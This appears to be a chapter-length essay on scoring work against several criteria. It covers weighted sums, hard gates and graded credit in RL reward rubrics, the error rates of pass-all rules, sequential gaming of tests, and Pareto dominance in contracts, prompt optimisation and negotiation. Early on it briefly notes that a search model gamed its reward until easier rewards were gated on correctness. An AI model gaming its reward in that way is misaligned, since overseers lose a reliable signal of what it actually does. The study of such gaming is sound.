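A strict rule may reject every answer to a question, giving them all the same reward and leaving the model nothing to learn from. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured this in a search task. When the reward recorded only whether a search had found the right material, 6.5 percent of the groups of attempts contained any difference in reward. A graded measure of search quality raised the share to 17.5 percent. But a reward that varied more often and still measured only search results kept the model learning without making it much better at finding material. Adding criteria from experts did make it better at this.

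In *What Broke & Why*, the developers stopped a search system from gaming its reward by making the easier parts of the reward depend on a correct answer. This gate worked because the measure of correctness gave partial credit, so a reasonable share of attempts passed. The paper recommends training on example answers first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier tasks if almost every attempt scores zero on correctness. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues more generally for partial credit early in training, when a model needs to learn that meeting one criterion out of three is better than meeting none.

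Converting each score to pass or fail can also discard information before any gate applies. When Fan and colleagues ranked answers by averaging their evaluator's raw confidence scores, they got the order exactly right for 75.3 percent of the groups of answers. When they first converted each score to pass or fail, they got only 31.4 percent right, partly because many answers tied. On a harder dataset, the figures were 14.9 and 2.3 percent.

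These problems affect a web agency less than a model in training, because the agency can see which requirement failed and fix it, while the training algorithm usually receives a single number. A client can therefore use a stricter rule for acceptance than a developer could use for training, as long as the evaluator reports the result on each criterion.

### Graded suppression

A less severe alternative is to reduce the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* does this with a method called GEAR. Before training, an AI model draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. For instance, credit for using evidence well might depend on the facts being right. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. This factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the second criterion applies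 only if the first is met.

The evaluator gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion is met. If a criterion has one prerequisite, with an adjusted score of q, its own adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ).

When there are several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies p by one such bracket for each, then adds up the adjusted scores with the usual weights.

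Suppose a website must send a correct order confirmation, which depends on a working payment page. The evaluator gives the confirmation 0.9 and the payment page only 0.3. In a plain sum, the confirmation counts as 0.9. Under GEAR, it counts as 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40 if the prerequisite is strong, and about 0.65 if it is weak. Under a hard gate that requires the payment page to score at least 0.5, the confirmation counts as zero.

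The researchers trained two models with each rule, using the same criteria, graphs and evaluator. The table shows average scores across three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graded suppression (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the sum. The researchers attribute this to AI evaluators being noisy and their scores not being reliable probabilities, so a gate discards credit that the answer deserved. In the website example, raising the payment score from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the credit for the confirmation from 0 to 0.9 under the hard gate, but only from 0.53 to 0.55 under GEAR with a strong prerequisite. A sum is also less sensitive to noise, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* points out, because independent errors on different criteria partly cancel. If five equally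 weighted scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A gate is exposed to the full error in a single score, and wrongful rejections become more common when there are several gates.

A check against human labels supports this explanation. When people judged that a prerequisite had been met, GEAR kept 65 percent of the dependent credit and hard gates kept 23 percent. In a larger check that relied on the evaluator's own scores, GEAR kept only 27 percent and hard gates kept 19 percent. Even graded suppression can therefore withhold much of the credit an answer has earned, perhaps because another prerequisite further up the chain has failed.

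Which criteria are linked matters as much as how strict the links are. On the medical benchmark, the sum scored 56.7 and GEAR 62.9, while a graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8. The researchers also wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depended on it and then added the scores. Averaged over both models and all three benchmarks, this raised the result from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Better wording therefore produced more than half of the gain, and a client can do the same without software, for example by asking for "a correct confirmation after a successful payment".

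These results are evidence against placing hard gates throughout a rubric when the evaluator is unreliable. The medical rubrics had about 11 criteria and 11 links each, and in the hard version every link was a gate. The results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who successfully used a single gate on an outcome that a program could check.

GEAR also leaves some compensation in place, because it reduces credit only along the links in its graph. In the website order, visual style doesn't depend on security, so the site that fails only on security would still score 80. If security is essential, the client needs a minimum for security itself.

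### Good enough or best?

A more radical argument for pass-or-fail criteria is that scores on different criteria can't meaningfully be added, just as grams can't be added to seconds. This would apply even if nobody gamed rubrics. People who score a pet's price and cuteness in "points" have invented an exchange rate between them, and they often adjust it until the total agrees with what they already thought. Asking whether each quality is good enough requires no exchange rate. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the product is 1 only if the option meets every goal.

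The argument that different qualities can't be added goes too far. A client who would pay £300 for a faster site and £200 for a better design has an exchange rate between the two, at least for changes of that size. Defenders of addition reply that people can convert each quality into how much they value it, then add those values where the qualities don't interact. Thresholds also require such judgements. The speed that counts as good enough usually depends on the price, so a client who sets limits on both has already weighed one against the other. The argument is more persuasive for qualities that a client would refuse to trade at any realistic price.

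Critics also object that pass-or-fail criteria select for mediocrity, because such criteria favour an option with no serious faults over one that is outstanding in most respects and weak in one. The objection is serious when the client is choosing research projects, where one exceptional success may be worth more than many adequate results. It matters less for a website order, because the client has specified what the site must do.

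A client can partly meet this objection by multiplying the pass-or-fail scores, each one or zero, by one graded measure, such as benefit per pound, and choosing the highest-scoring option among those that pass. To use several graded measures, the client can first remove the options that fail and then rank the rest by a weighted sum. But a provider that has already won the contract has a financial reason to seek higher scores only if they bring a reward, such as a bonus or a better chance of winning the next order.

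## What errors and new kinds of gaming do hard thresholds create?

When a deliverable must pass every criterion, each added criterion gives the evaluator another chance to reject good work by mistake. Suppose a website meets every criterion, and an imperfect evaluator passes it on each one with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the site passes all the criteria 77 percent of the time when there are five (0.95⁵), 60 percent when there are ten, and 21 percent when there are thirty. To accept 95 percent of sound sites, the evaluator can wrongly fail a site on each criterion at most about 1 percent of the time with five criteria, and 0.17 percent with thirty.

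Errors often have a common cause, though. An evaluator who opens an outdated copy of the site may fail it on every criterion. When errors are shared like this, evaluators reject fewer sound sites than when errors are independent, because the errors fall on the same few sites. In the table, the error rate on each criterion stays at 5 percent, and the proportion that comes from one shared cause varies.

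| Number of criteria | Sound sites accepted, all errors independent | Half of each error rate shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 30 | 21% | 45% | 95% |

False acceptance, by contrast, becomes less common as the list grows. Suppose a site fails only on security, and the evaluator misses that fault one time in five but correctly passes the site on each other criterion 95 percent of the time. With independent errors, the site passes a list of five criteria 0.2 × 0.95⁴ of the time, or 16 percent, and a list of thirty 4.5 percent of the time. The whole drop comes from wrongly failing the insecure site on criteria that it meets. Its chance of acceptance is about a fifth of a sound site's on either list. Extra criteria help the client tell good sites from bad ones only if they cover faults that some sites have.

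Correlation between the evaluator's errors also raises the rate of false acceptance. A site with two faults passes the list of five about 3 percent of the time if the evaluator misses each fault independently, but 17 percent of the time if the evaluator always misses both or neither.

The table below shows what the client in the website order gains and loses by giving up the weighted sum. It uses the same error rates and assumes independent errors and a passing total of 80.

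| Rule | Sound sites accepted | Sites without security accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 83% |
| Every criterion must pass, one check each | 77% | 16% |
| The same, with a second check of any failed criterion | 99% | 36% |
| The same, with up to three checks | 99.9% | 49% |

The weighted sum rejects fewer sound sites but accepts insecure ones almost as often as sound ones. Giving rejected sites a second check lets nearly all the sound sites through, but it also more than doubles the number of insecure sites that pass. Both effects will be smaller if the evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes, which is likely for an AI model as consistent as the *RFC* commenter's.

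### What examiners have found

People who design professional examinations must also choose between adding up marks and requiring a pass in every part. Onishi et al. (2018) calculated the results under both rules for 251 candidates in Japan's certification examination for family doctors. The candidates took a multiple-choice test, submitted a portfolio of case reports, and examined people trained to play patients. Physicians marked the candidates' clinical skills in those encounters, and the people playing patients marked their communication.

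Between 4.4 and 7.6 percent of candidates failed each of the four parts. Requiring a pass in all four would fail 18.7 percent of candidates, against 4.8 percent on a weighted sum, a difference of about 35 people. If failures on the four parts had been independent, 22.9 percent would have failed at least one, so correlation between the parts kept only a few candidates from failing. The results don't show how many of the 35 had a real weakness and how many had a bad day.

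Onishi et al. report a reliability of 0.33 for the all-parts rule and 0.86 for the sum. The gap exaggerates the difference because 0.33 measures how consistently the rule would repeat its pass-or-fail decisions, after allowing for chance, while 0.86 measures the precision of a total score. It is fairer to compare the all-parts rule before and after merging the two sets of marks for the patient encounters, which were closely correlated. Merging them left three parts to pass instead of four and raised the consistency of the decisions from 0.33 to 0.50. Similarly, a client can average several measurements of page speed and apply one minimum to the average, instead of requiring each measurement to pass.

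To estimate how many failures are mistakes, an examiner needs a model of what the candidates really know. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, built one for 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written examinations and a practical one. They used the spread and reliability of the marks to estimate what the marks would look like without measurement error, then calculated how often error moves a student across the pass mark.

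According to the model, no single examination wrongly failed more than 2 percent of qualified students, but requiring students to pass all three wrongly failed 3.5 percent. This requirement also stopped a larger share of unqualified students. About a third of those who lacked the knowledge for one examination would pass it anyway, while 17 percent of those unqualified in at least one subject would pass all three.

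Of the students who failed, 64 percent were qualified, even though the false rejection rate was only 3.5 percent, because just 2.3 percent of all the students were unqualified. Similarly, if 95 percent of a good agency's sites are sound and the rest lack security, 84 percent of the sites that the five-criterion rule refuses, with one check per criterion, will be sound. So a refusal by itself is weak evidence against a provider with a good record.

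Heidelberg students may retake each examination twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, only 0.23 percent of qualified students would fail all three, but 53 percent of unqualified students would eventually pass. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe the same problem in tests for entry to a profession. Examiners can average a candidate's scores or raise the pass mark for later attempts, though a higher mark may be unfair to repeat candidates. A website provider, unlike a student, can show exactly what has changed, so the client can refuse to recheck a failed criterion until the provider has changed something relevant or pointed to a specific error in the evaluation.

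Margolis and colleagues recommend weighing the two errors by their consequences. Passing an incompetent doctor may lead to a patient's death, while failing competent doctors leaves the public with fewer of them. The same reasoning supports using different rules for different criteria when judging a website, such as an automatic second check for style and a stricter procedure for security.

### Stopping at the line

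Hard thresholds also change where people put their effort. Suppose a school earns credit for every pupil who scores at least 60, and each pupil's mark varies around a true level with a standard deviation of 5. An extra lesson raises a pupil's true level by 3 points. For a pupil who starts at 58, it raises the chance of passing from 34 to 58 percent. For one who starts at 40, it adds about 0.03 percentage points, and for one who starts at 75, about 0.1. A school that cares only about the number of passes will give the lesson to the pupil at 58.

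Many American schools came under this kind of pressure in 2002, when they began to be judged under the No Child Left Behind Act by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago fifth-graders tested that year with fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores but were tested in 2001, before the law applied. Reading and mathematics scores rose in the middle of the distribution, but roughly the lowest-scoring fifth made no clear gain, and the evidence for the highest scorers was mixed. A similar reform in Chicago in 1996 had produced much the same pattern.

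Neal and Schanzenbach observed scores, not how teachers spent their time, so the gains may have another cause. But proficiency standards varied in difficulty between grades and subjects, and the pattern of gains suggests that teachers focused on pupils near whichever standard applied. The chapter on school accountability in *Educational Measurement* (2025), a handbook of testing research, finds some evidence that schools widely target these "bubble kids" but describes the effect on pupils' performance as unclear.

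A threshold can distort behaviour and still do good. English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Waiting times bunched just before the limit, and Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured the target's effect by comparing the actual distribution of waits with an estimate of the distribution without the target. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to expensive hospital beds, which ended the measured wait. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by 14 percent, and the evidence suggested that shorter waits were the reason. Bunching therefore shows that people are responding to a threshold, but whether they do harm depends on how they meet it.

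A provider has little reason to do much better than a threshold requires, except to leave a margin for errors in evaluation. If a site must score at least 60 on each of five criteria, and the evaluator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5, a site whose true score is 65 on every criterion passes 42 percent of the time. A site at 70 passes 89 percent of the time, and one at 75 passes 99 percent. The provider may therefore have to do more work than the client asked for to protect itself against the evaluator's errors.

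Abandoning hopeless cases is more worrying for a client. An agency with several unfinished websites may concentrate on those close to passing and neglect one with a serious security problem. The neglected site's client then gets less attention than it would from an agency paid for each improvement.

### Passing one check at a time

A conjunctive rule is supposed to apply every criterion to the same version of a deliverable. But a client may check a website's content in March, its speed in April and its security in May, while the provider keeps revising it. The site then passes every check, though perhaps no single version has met all the criteria.

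*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for people who face a series of tests, such as job candidates or loan applicants. The candidate knows every test and can alter some measured features before each one. Larger alterations are harder to make, and none of them makes the candidate better qualified.

In one example, a candidate starts at the point (0, 0) and must satisfy two conditions:

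4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ 1.

The effort a change takes equals the distance moved. The shortest move that meets both conditions at once is to (1, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the candidate can move to (0, 0.25) to pass the first, then to (1, 0.25) to pass the second, for a total distance of 1.25. The candidate then no longer meets the first condition, but nobody checks it again.

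Testing in sequence never requires more effort from the candidate than testing jointly, because a candidate who satisfies all the tests at once can pass them in any order without further changes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that there is no upper limit to the effort saved. A website with e hours of engineering and a level of image detail q, which starts at zero, can illustrate their proof. The appearance check requires e/30 + q ≥ 1 and the speed check requires e/30 − q ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions shows that meeting both at once takes at least 30 hours of engineering. But if the checks are separate, the provider can raise q to 1 for the first and then lower it to −1 for the second. This takes 3 hours if each unit of detail takes an hour to change, and the client ends up with a fast site full of blurred pictures.

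The trick works only when the checks conflict. Cohen and colleagues show that if improving any feature never makes a candidate fail another test, the candidate gains nothing by changing between tests. Websites have many such conflicts, and they can cause trouble even when nobody is gaming. For example, a security update made in May may break the payment page that passed in April.

Cohen and colleagues propose raising every threshold by the largest change a candidate can make. No unqualified candidate can then pass, and under some technical conditions, no other linear tests that keep out every unqualified candidate accept more qualified ones. With these higher thresholds, testing in sequence accepts more qualified candidates than testing jointly, because qualified candidates, like unqualified ones, find it easier to pass one test at a time. But the defence assumes that qualified candidates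 will also alter themselves for the tests. An honest provider who doesn't would have to meet an inflated standard. The defence also can't be used for a yes-or-no criterion such as "customers can pay by card", which has no threshold to raise.

A final joint check is simpler. The provider freezes one version of the site, and the evaluator applies every criterion to that version before the client accepts it. Cohen and colleagues use joint testing as a benchmark and don't recommend this procedure for websites, but the procedure follows from their result that separate tests are never harder to game than a joint test. The earlier checks can continue as advice to the provider. If the site must also pass them, a sound site could be wrongly rejected in two rounds instead of one.

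### Passing in name only

Even a joint check fails if the site can meet a criterion without giving the client what they wanted. For example, if an accessibility criterion requires a text description for every image, the provider could meet it by entering the word "image" each time.

A conjunctive rule can make this kind of deception more attractive. Under the weighted sum, the provider in the website order could skip security and still pass, so it had no need to fake it. Under the conjunctive rule, spending an hour on a padlock image and a page of reassuring text would save 11 hours if it satisfied the evaluator. The client would get an insecure site under either rule, but under the weighted sum the evaluator would at least report a zero for security instead of a pass.

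Clients can make faking harder by describing a result instead of a feature. For example, "An outside tester cannot read stored card numbers" is harder to satisfy with a picture than "the site has security measures". Combining several requirements in one sentence is a poor way to shorten the list because it can cause the partial-credit errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

The party that sets a threshold can also make it easier to meet without changing its name. *Educational Measurement* reports that when researchers mapped American states' "proficient" scores under No Child Left Behind onto a common national scale, the standards differed widely in difficulty. A pupil rated proficient in one state could fall short in another with the same knowledge. A contract that requires a site to be "fast" or "secure" similarly lets whoever later defines the word choose an easy standard.

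### Lists that grow

Clients also have reasons to keep adding criteria. Adding a line to a contract takes almost no effort and may prevent a bad acceptance. A manager who leaves out a requirement that later proves important may get the blame, while the provider bears most of the loss when a client wrongly refuses a sound site. A long list also helps a client who would rather not pay, because it offers more trivial defects to point to.

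There is little direct evidence that lists grow in this way. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017) notes that some developers of professional examinations have added must-pass items to an existing total-score requirement because the stakes are high. The items might concern a mistake that would endanger the public, so adding them may well be justified.

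Occupational licensing is a looser comparison, since a licence is a hard threshold for entering a job. Margolis and colleagues cite counts of more than 800 licensed professions in the United States in 1982 and more than 1,100 in 2015. Part of the increase comes from new kinds of work, but professions have also sought licensing to gain credibility and protection. In Utah, the board that licenses barbers and cosmetologists ordered a hair braider to stop working without a licence. A court found that her work fell outside the board's role of protecting the public. People who already meet a requirement may benefit when it keeps others out, whether or not it makes the work safer.

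Whether another criterion is worth adding depends on how common the fault is and how much harm it does. Suppose 10 sites in 1,000 have a fault that no existing criterion covers. A new check catches 8 of them but also wrongly refuses 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50 sites. The check is worth adding only if accepting a faulty site does more than about six times as much harm as refusing a sound one. A fault that lets card numbers be stolen could easily meet that condition, unlike a slightly wrong shade of blue. But if the provider bears the loss from those 50 refusals, a client who counts only its own losses will want checks for both faults.

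## What can a Pareto criterion decide?

A client can also judge a website by comparing it with another one. Suppose a provider hands over a draft in April and revised versions in May and June, and the evaluator measures all three.

| Measure | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test payments completed, out of 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| Accessibility faults | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Pages with wrong content | 5 | 5 | 2 |
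| Security holes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Style rating, out of 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The May version dominates the April draft because it is better on three measures and equal on the other two. The June version is better than the May version on four measures but one point worse on style, so neither dominates the other, even though almost any client would prefer the June version.

A contract should state whether the new version must be better or just no worse. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022), which studies a search algorithm based on dominance, calls the looser standard *weak* dominance. A provider can meet this standard by resubmitting the April draft unchanged.

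Neither party can overturn May's win over April by arguing for different positive weights. The difference between the two weighted totals is the sum of each criterion's weight times its improvement from April to May. Three criteria improved and none got worse, so this sum is positive whatever positive weights are used.

Changing the units doesn't help either. If a rescaling g always turns a higher score into a higher number, then g(a) ≥ g(b) exactly when a ≥ b, so every comparison stays the same. A bidder also gains nothing by arranging for a weak third bid, because whether A dominates B depends only on A and B. Such a bid did reverse a ranking when the client rescaled scores to fit the bids.

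This protection ends if somebody converts the scores to pass or fail. Suppose site X scores 90 for security and 70 for style, and site Y scores 50 and 80. Neither dominates the other. With a pass line of 60 on both criteria, X passes both and Y passes only style, so X dominates Y. With a line of 75, each passes one criterion, so neither dominates. With a line of 40, both sites pass both criteria and tie. Someone who draws the line after seeing the scores can therefore create or remove a winner.

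Splitting a criterion can also stop a Pareto comparison from picking a winner. Replacing "style" with fonts, colours and images gives the weaker site three chances instead of one to be better at something, and being better at one thing is enough to keep it from being dominated. The split doesn't give style more weight, although it could in a weighted sum.

### What a weighted total can miss

Consider three options scored on two criteria: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another. If the first criterion has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the third option, although it is the only one that scores above zero on both criteria. A client who ranked the options by their lowest score, or by the product of their scores, would choose it.

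With more criteria, a weighted sum can miss much better compromises. Suppose five agencies each offer a site that scores 1 on four requirements and 0 on the fifth, and each fails a different requirement. A sixth agency offers a site that scores 0.79 on all five. If the weights add up to 1, the smallest is at most 0.2, so the site that fails on that requirement totals at least 0.8. The sixth site always totals 0.79, so whatever weights the client picks, the winner is a site that fails one requirement completely.

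Dominance doesn't select the sixth site either. It only keeps the site in the running, along with the five others.

If all the weights in a sum are positive, the option with the highest total is never dominated, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) call this the *optimality* objective in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*. The paper studies ratings of American hospitals, where agencies condense hundreds of measures, such as death and readmission rates, into a few published scores. Under its stricter *improvement* objective, a hospital that does at least as well on every published score must also do at least as well on every underlying measure.

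Any sum with positive weights meets the optimality objective, but a single score is not always enough to meet the improvement objective. The number of scores an agency needs depends on how the measures can move together. In one example, death rates from pneumonia and from COVID-19 rise and fall together along a straight line, so publishing either is enough. In another, a hospital can lower its pneumonia death rate only by overusing antibiotics. The agency then has to publish both the death rate and antibiotic overuse, because publishing only the one that improved would hide the decline in the other.

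In a third example with four measures, the sum of the first and third always equals the sum of the second and fourth. The agency can publish three scores instead of four, but only by giving some measures negative weights. A hospital's published score could then fall even if the hospital improved two measures and worsened none.

The savings depend on exact relationships. If two death rates merely tend to move together, a hospital can still lower one while the other rises, so under the theorem both are needed. The requirements of a website are mostly related in this looser way. An agency can improve style while security gets worse, so a client who wants to be sure that nothing has deteriorated needs all five results.

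The optimality objective alone does little to prevent lopsided results. As *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* points out, when two people divide goods between them, the undominated divisions usually include those that give everything to one person. A website on which the provider spent every hour on style may also be undominated, if no achievable site looks as good and does anything else better.

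### How often neither option wins

Suppose two sites have independent scores on each of d criteria, with no ties. The first site is better on any one criterion with probability 1/2, and on all of them with probability 1/2ᵈ. The same goes for the second site, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × 1/2ᵈ, or

2¹⁻ᵈ,

a formula also given in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021).

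Real scores are rarely independent, since a competent agency tends to do well on most criteria. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 2/(d + 1), which falls much more slowly as d grows than it does for independent scores.

| Number of criteria | One site dominates, independent scores | One site dominates, correlation of 0.5 |
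|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 30 | about 1 in 540 million | 6% |

Even in the second column, most comparisons on five criteria are undecided. The correlation can also be negative. If two agencies have the same budget and waste none of it, any extra hours one spends on security have to come from something else, so one will rarely dominate the other.

Adding bids doesn't solve the problem. Among ten bids with independent scores, on average about three are undominated with two criteria and about eight with five. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites a study of artificial test problems in which fewer than 5 percent of all solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99 percent with twenty.

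### Escaping by being good at one thing

A provider can exploit this lack of a verdict. Suppose its site scores 0.4 on all five requirements and a rival's scores 0.8, so the rival's site dominates. If the provider then spends two hours raising its style score to 0.85, the rival's site no longer dominates. In the website order's weighted sum, where style has 10 points out of 100, the same work would raise the provider's total from 40 to 44.5, against the rival's 80. Under dominance, a small lead on the least important criterion is enough to prevent a verdict. The provider may not need to do any work if it can get a new criterion added on which its site already leads, such as the number of fonts.

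The provider's gain depends on how the contract treats undecided cases. If the client must pay unless an agreed reference site dominates the delivered one, the provider needs to beat the reference on only one criterion. Two hours of styling could then be enough to get paid for a bad site.

Suppose instead that the client must pay only if the delivered site is at least as good as the reference on every criterion. Styling then can't make up for the other four scores. But this turns dominance into a conjunctive rule, with the reference's score on each criterion as the minimum. The rule protects the client as hard thresholds do, but it also has their drawbacks, including that a client can use a trivial defect as an excuse not to pay.

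Measurement error can easily make a deliverable look worse than the reference on some criterion when it isn't. Suppose the delivered site is exactly as good as the reference on five criteria, and the errors on each are independent and equally likely to favour either site. The delivered site will then appear at least as good on all five only 1 time in 32.

### References, tolerances and fallbacks

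The parties therefore have to settle several things before the work starts, beginning with what to compare the site with. An earlier draft is convenient, but the provider can make the final version look good by handing in a poor draft. A rival's bid is harder for the provider to manipulate, but it describes a site that nobody has built and may promise more than anyone could deliver. An existing site that both parties accept as a sample avoids both problems. The evaluator should measure it alongside the delivered site, so that a slow connection or a strict mood affects both.

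A tolerance prevents negligible losses from blocking a verdict. If δᵢ is the largest difference on criterion i that the parties agree to ignore, x beats y if

sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) − δᵢ for every criterion i, and
sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(y) + δⱼ for at least one criterion j.

With a tolerance of one point on style and none on the other measures, the June version beats the May version. The tolerance must also apply to the second condition, that the winner is better on at least one measure. Otherwise, with a one-point tolerance on both criteria, a site that scored 7.0 and 7.5 and a site that scored 7.5 and 7.0 would each beat the other.

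Tolerances also allow for measurement error. If each tolerance is twice the standard deviation of the error in a measured difference, a site exactly as good as the reference will appear no worse on all five criteria 89 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent without tolerances.

Tolerances bring back some of the judgement that dominance was supposed to avoid, since somebody has to decide how large a drop in style is negligible. A provider can also abuse them if each version has to match only the one before it, because the style rating can then fall from 7 to 1 in six revisions that are each within tolerance. The parties can prevent this by comparing every version with the original reference.

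The list of criteria should be short. Averaging related measurements helps shorten it, as it does with hard thresholds, but like a weighted sum, it lets a high score on one measurement offset a low score on another. It therefore suits measurements that the client is willing to trade against each other.

Finally, the contract needs a fallback for cases the Pareto criterion leaves undecided. The client might keep the reference version, choose freely, or take the cheaper option. Using a weighted sum as the fallback may defeat the purpose of the Pareto criterion, because with five independent criteria the sum, with its weaknesses, would decide 94 percent of comparisons.

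### Thresholds first, then dominance

Many of these difficulties shrink if the dominance comparison leaves out essential requirements. Suppose the client in the website order sets hard thresholds for payment, accessibility, content and security, and compares finished sites from four agencies on three other qualities.

| Site | Essential requirements | Loading time | Style rating | Time to publish a new page |
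|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails security | 1.0 seconds | 9 | 5 minutes |
| B | Passes all | 2.0 seconds | 7 | 10 minutes |
| C | Passes all | 2.4 seconds | 7 | 12 minutes |
| D | Passes all | 1.5 seconds | 6 | 10 minutes |

The thresholds remove A. Among the rest, B dominates C because it loads faster, is quicker to update and looks just as good. B and D both remain, since D loads faster and B looks better.

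Suppose the parties had agreed in advance to ignore differences of up to 0.6 seconds in loading, half a point in style and one minute in publishing. D's half-second lead in loading would no longer count, but B's full-point lead in style would, so B would win. With a loading tolerance of 0.4 seconds, the case would have stayed undecided. The client should therefore fix the tolerances before seeing any of the sites.

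The order of the steps matters. Site A is better than every other site on all three extra qualities. If the client had first discarded every site that another site beat on those qualities, only A would have remained, and A would then have failed on security.

An agency can still excel at one extra, such as publishing time, to keep a mediocre site from being dominated. This harms the client less than before, because the site has already passed the checks for payment, accessibility, content and security. One site also dominates the other more often when they are compared on three extras instead of five criteria, in 25 percent of cases instead of 6 percent if the scores are independent.

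### Choosing what to improve next

Some AI developers use dominance to decide which candidates deserve more work, a decision that doesn't require a single winner. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that improves prompts, the written instructions given to an AI model. The system starts with one prompt and builds a pool of revised ones, scoring each on every task in a validation set and using the tasks as the criteria.

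To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA finds the highest score so far on each task and lists the prompts that achieved it. It removes any listed prompt that another one dominates, then picks one of the rest at random, so that a prompt with the top score on six tasks is three times as likely to be picked as one with the top score on two. A language model reads a record of the chosen prompt's successes and failures and writes a revision. If the revision scores higher than the original on a small batch of tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

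Agrawal and colleagues compared this selection method with two others, keeping the rest of the system the same. One always revised the prompt with the highest average score, and the other, beam search, kept the four best prompts. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on two tests of finding and combining information (HotpotQA and HoVer), one of following instructions (IFBench) and one of protecting private data (PUPA).

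| How the system chose prompts to revise | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Highest average score | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam search | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's Pareto-based selection | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

Pareto-based selection produced roughly twice the gain of always revising the highest-scoring prompt, and it did best on all four tests. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a search that always revises the top prompt tends to get stuck. In one run, such a search found a better prompt at the first attempt, then used up its budget trying to improve it. A prompt that is mediocre on average but best at a few tasks may contain an idea that later revisions can build on. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) also describes the method as a way to keep such prompts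 available.

With dozens of tasks, nearly every prompt could be undominated, and dominance can't choose among undominated prompts. GEPA avoids this problem by considering only prompts that are best on at least one task. This rule excludes compromises, so in the earlier example it would keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) but pass over (0.45, 0.45), as a weighted sum does.

The system also goes back to an average for its final choice. *AdaGEPA* (2026) confirms that the system returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set, and that removing dominated prompts affects only which prompts it revises. A prompt that survives by being good at one task, the same trick that protected the badly built website, therefore gets only a chance of further revision. A client could use dominance in the same way to shortlist early designs, when keeping a weak one for another week does little harm.

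### Settlements that leave nobody worse off

A client and a provider negotiating over a disputed site can apply dominance to their own interests instead of the site's qualities. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. An agreement is *Pareto optimal* if no such change is possible.

Raiffa argues in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* that negotiations often end in agreements that the parties could improve for everyone. If two countries negotiate over 25 economic issues, there may be millions of possible agreements, most of them inefficient. Negotiators also tend to seek a fair result on each group of issues separately, so they miss trades in which one side gives way on economics in return for a gain on security.

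The remedy in Raiffa's *Post-settlement settlements* is for the parties to keep looking for a better deal after they have agreed. According to Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, they pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they could improve it for both. Negotiators who do this often discover interests they had left unexplored.

Suppose a settlement requires the provider to repair the site's security by the end of June and the client to pay £8,000. Having the repair two weeks sooner would be worth £600 to the client and would cost the provider £300 in overtime. If they make the deadline two weeks earlier and raise the price by £400, the client gains £200 and the provider gains £100.

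This procedure has the reference and the fallback that a Pareto criterion needs, since the first settlement can stand if the parties find nothing better. But any price rise between £300 and £600 leaves both parties better off, and dominance doesn't determine how to share the gain. Each party therefore has a reason to misstate its figures. A provider that claims the overtime costs £500 will probably get more than £400. Raiffa warns that a negotiator who shares information too freely may weaken their own claims. A party that expects a second round might also hold back an easy concession in the first.

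Parties who can't agree on the main question can still agree on smaller improvements. Prescott and Spier argue that nearly every legal dispute is partly settled in this sense. The parties may keep fighting in court but agree to modify the award, the issues or the procedure. A client and a provider who disagree about whether a site is secure could still save money by hiring one tester together instead of one each.

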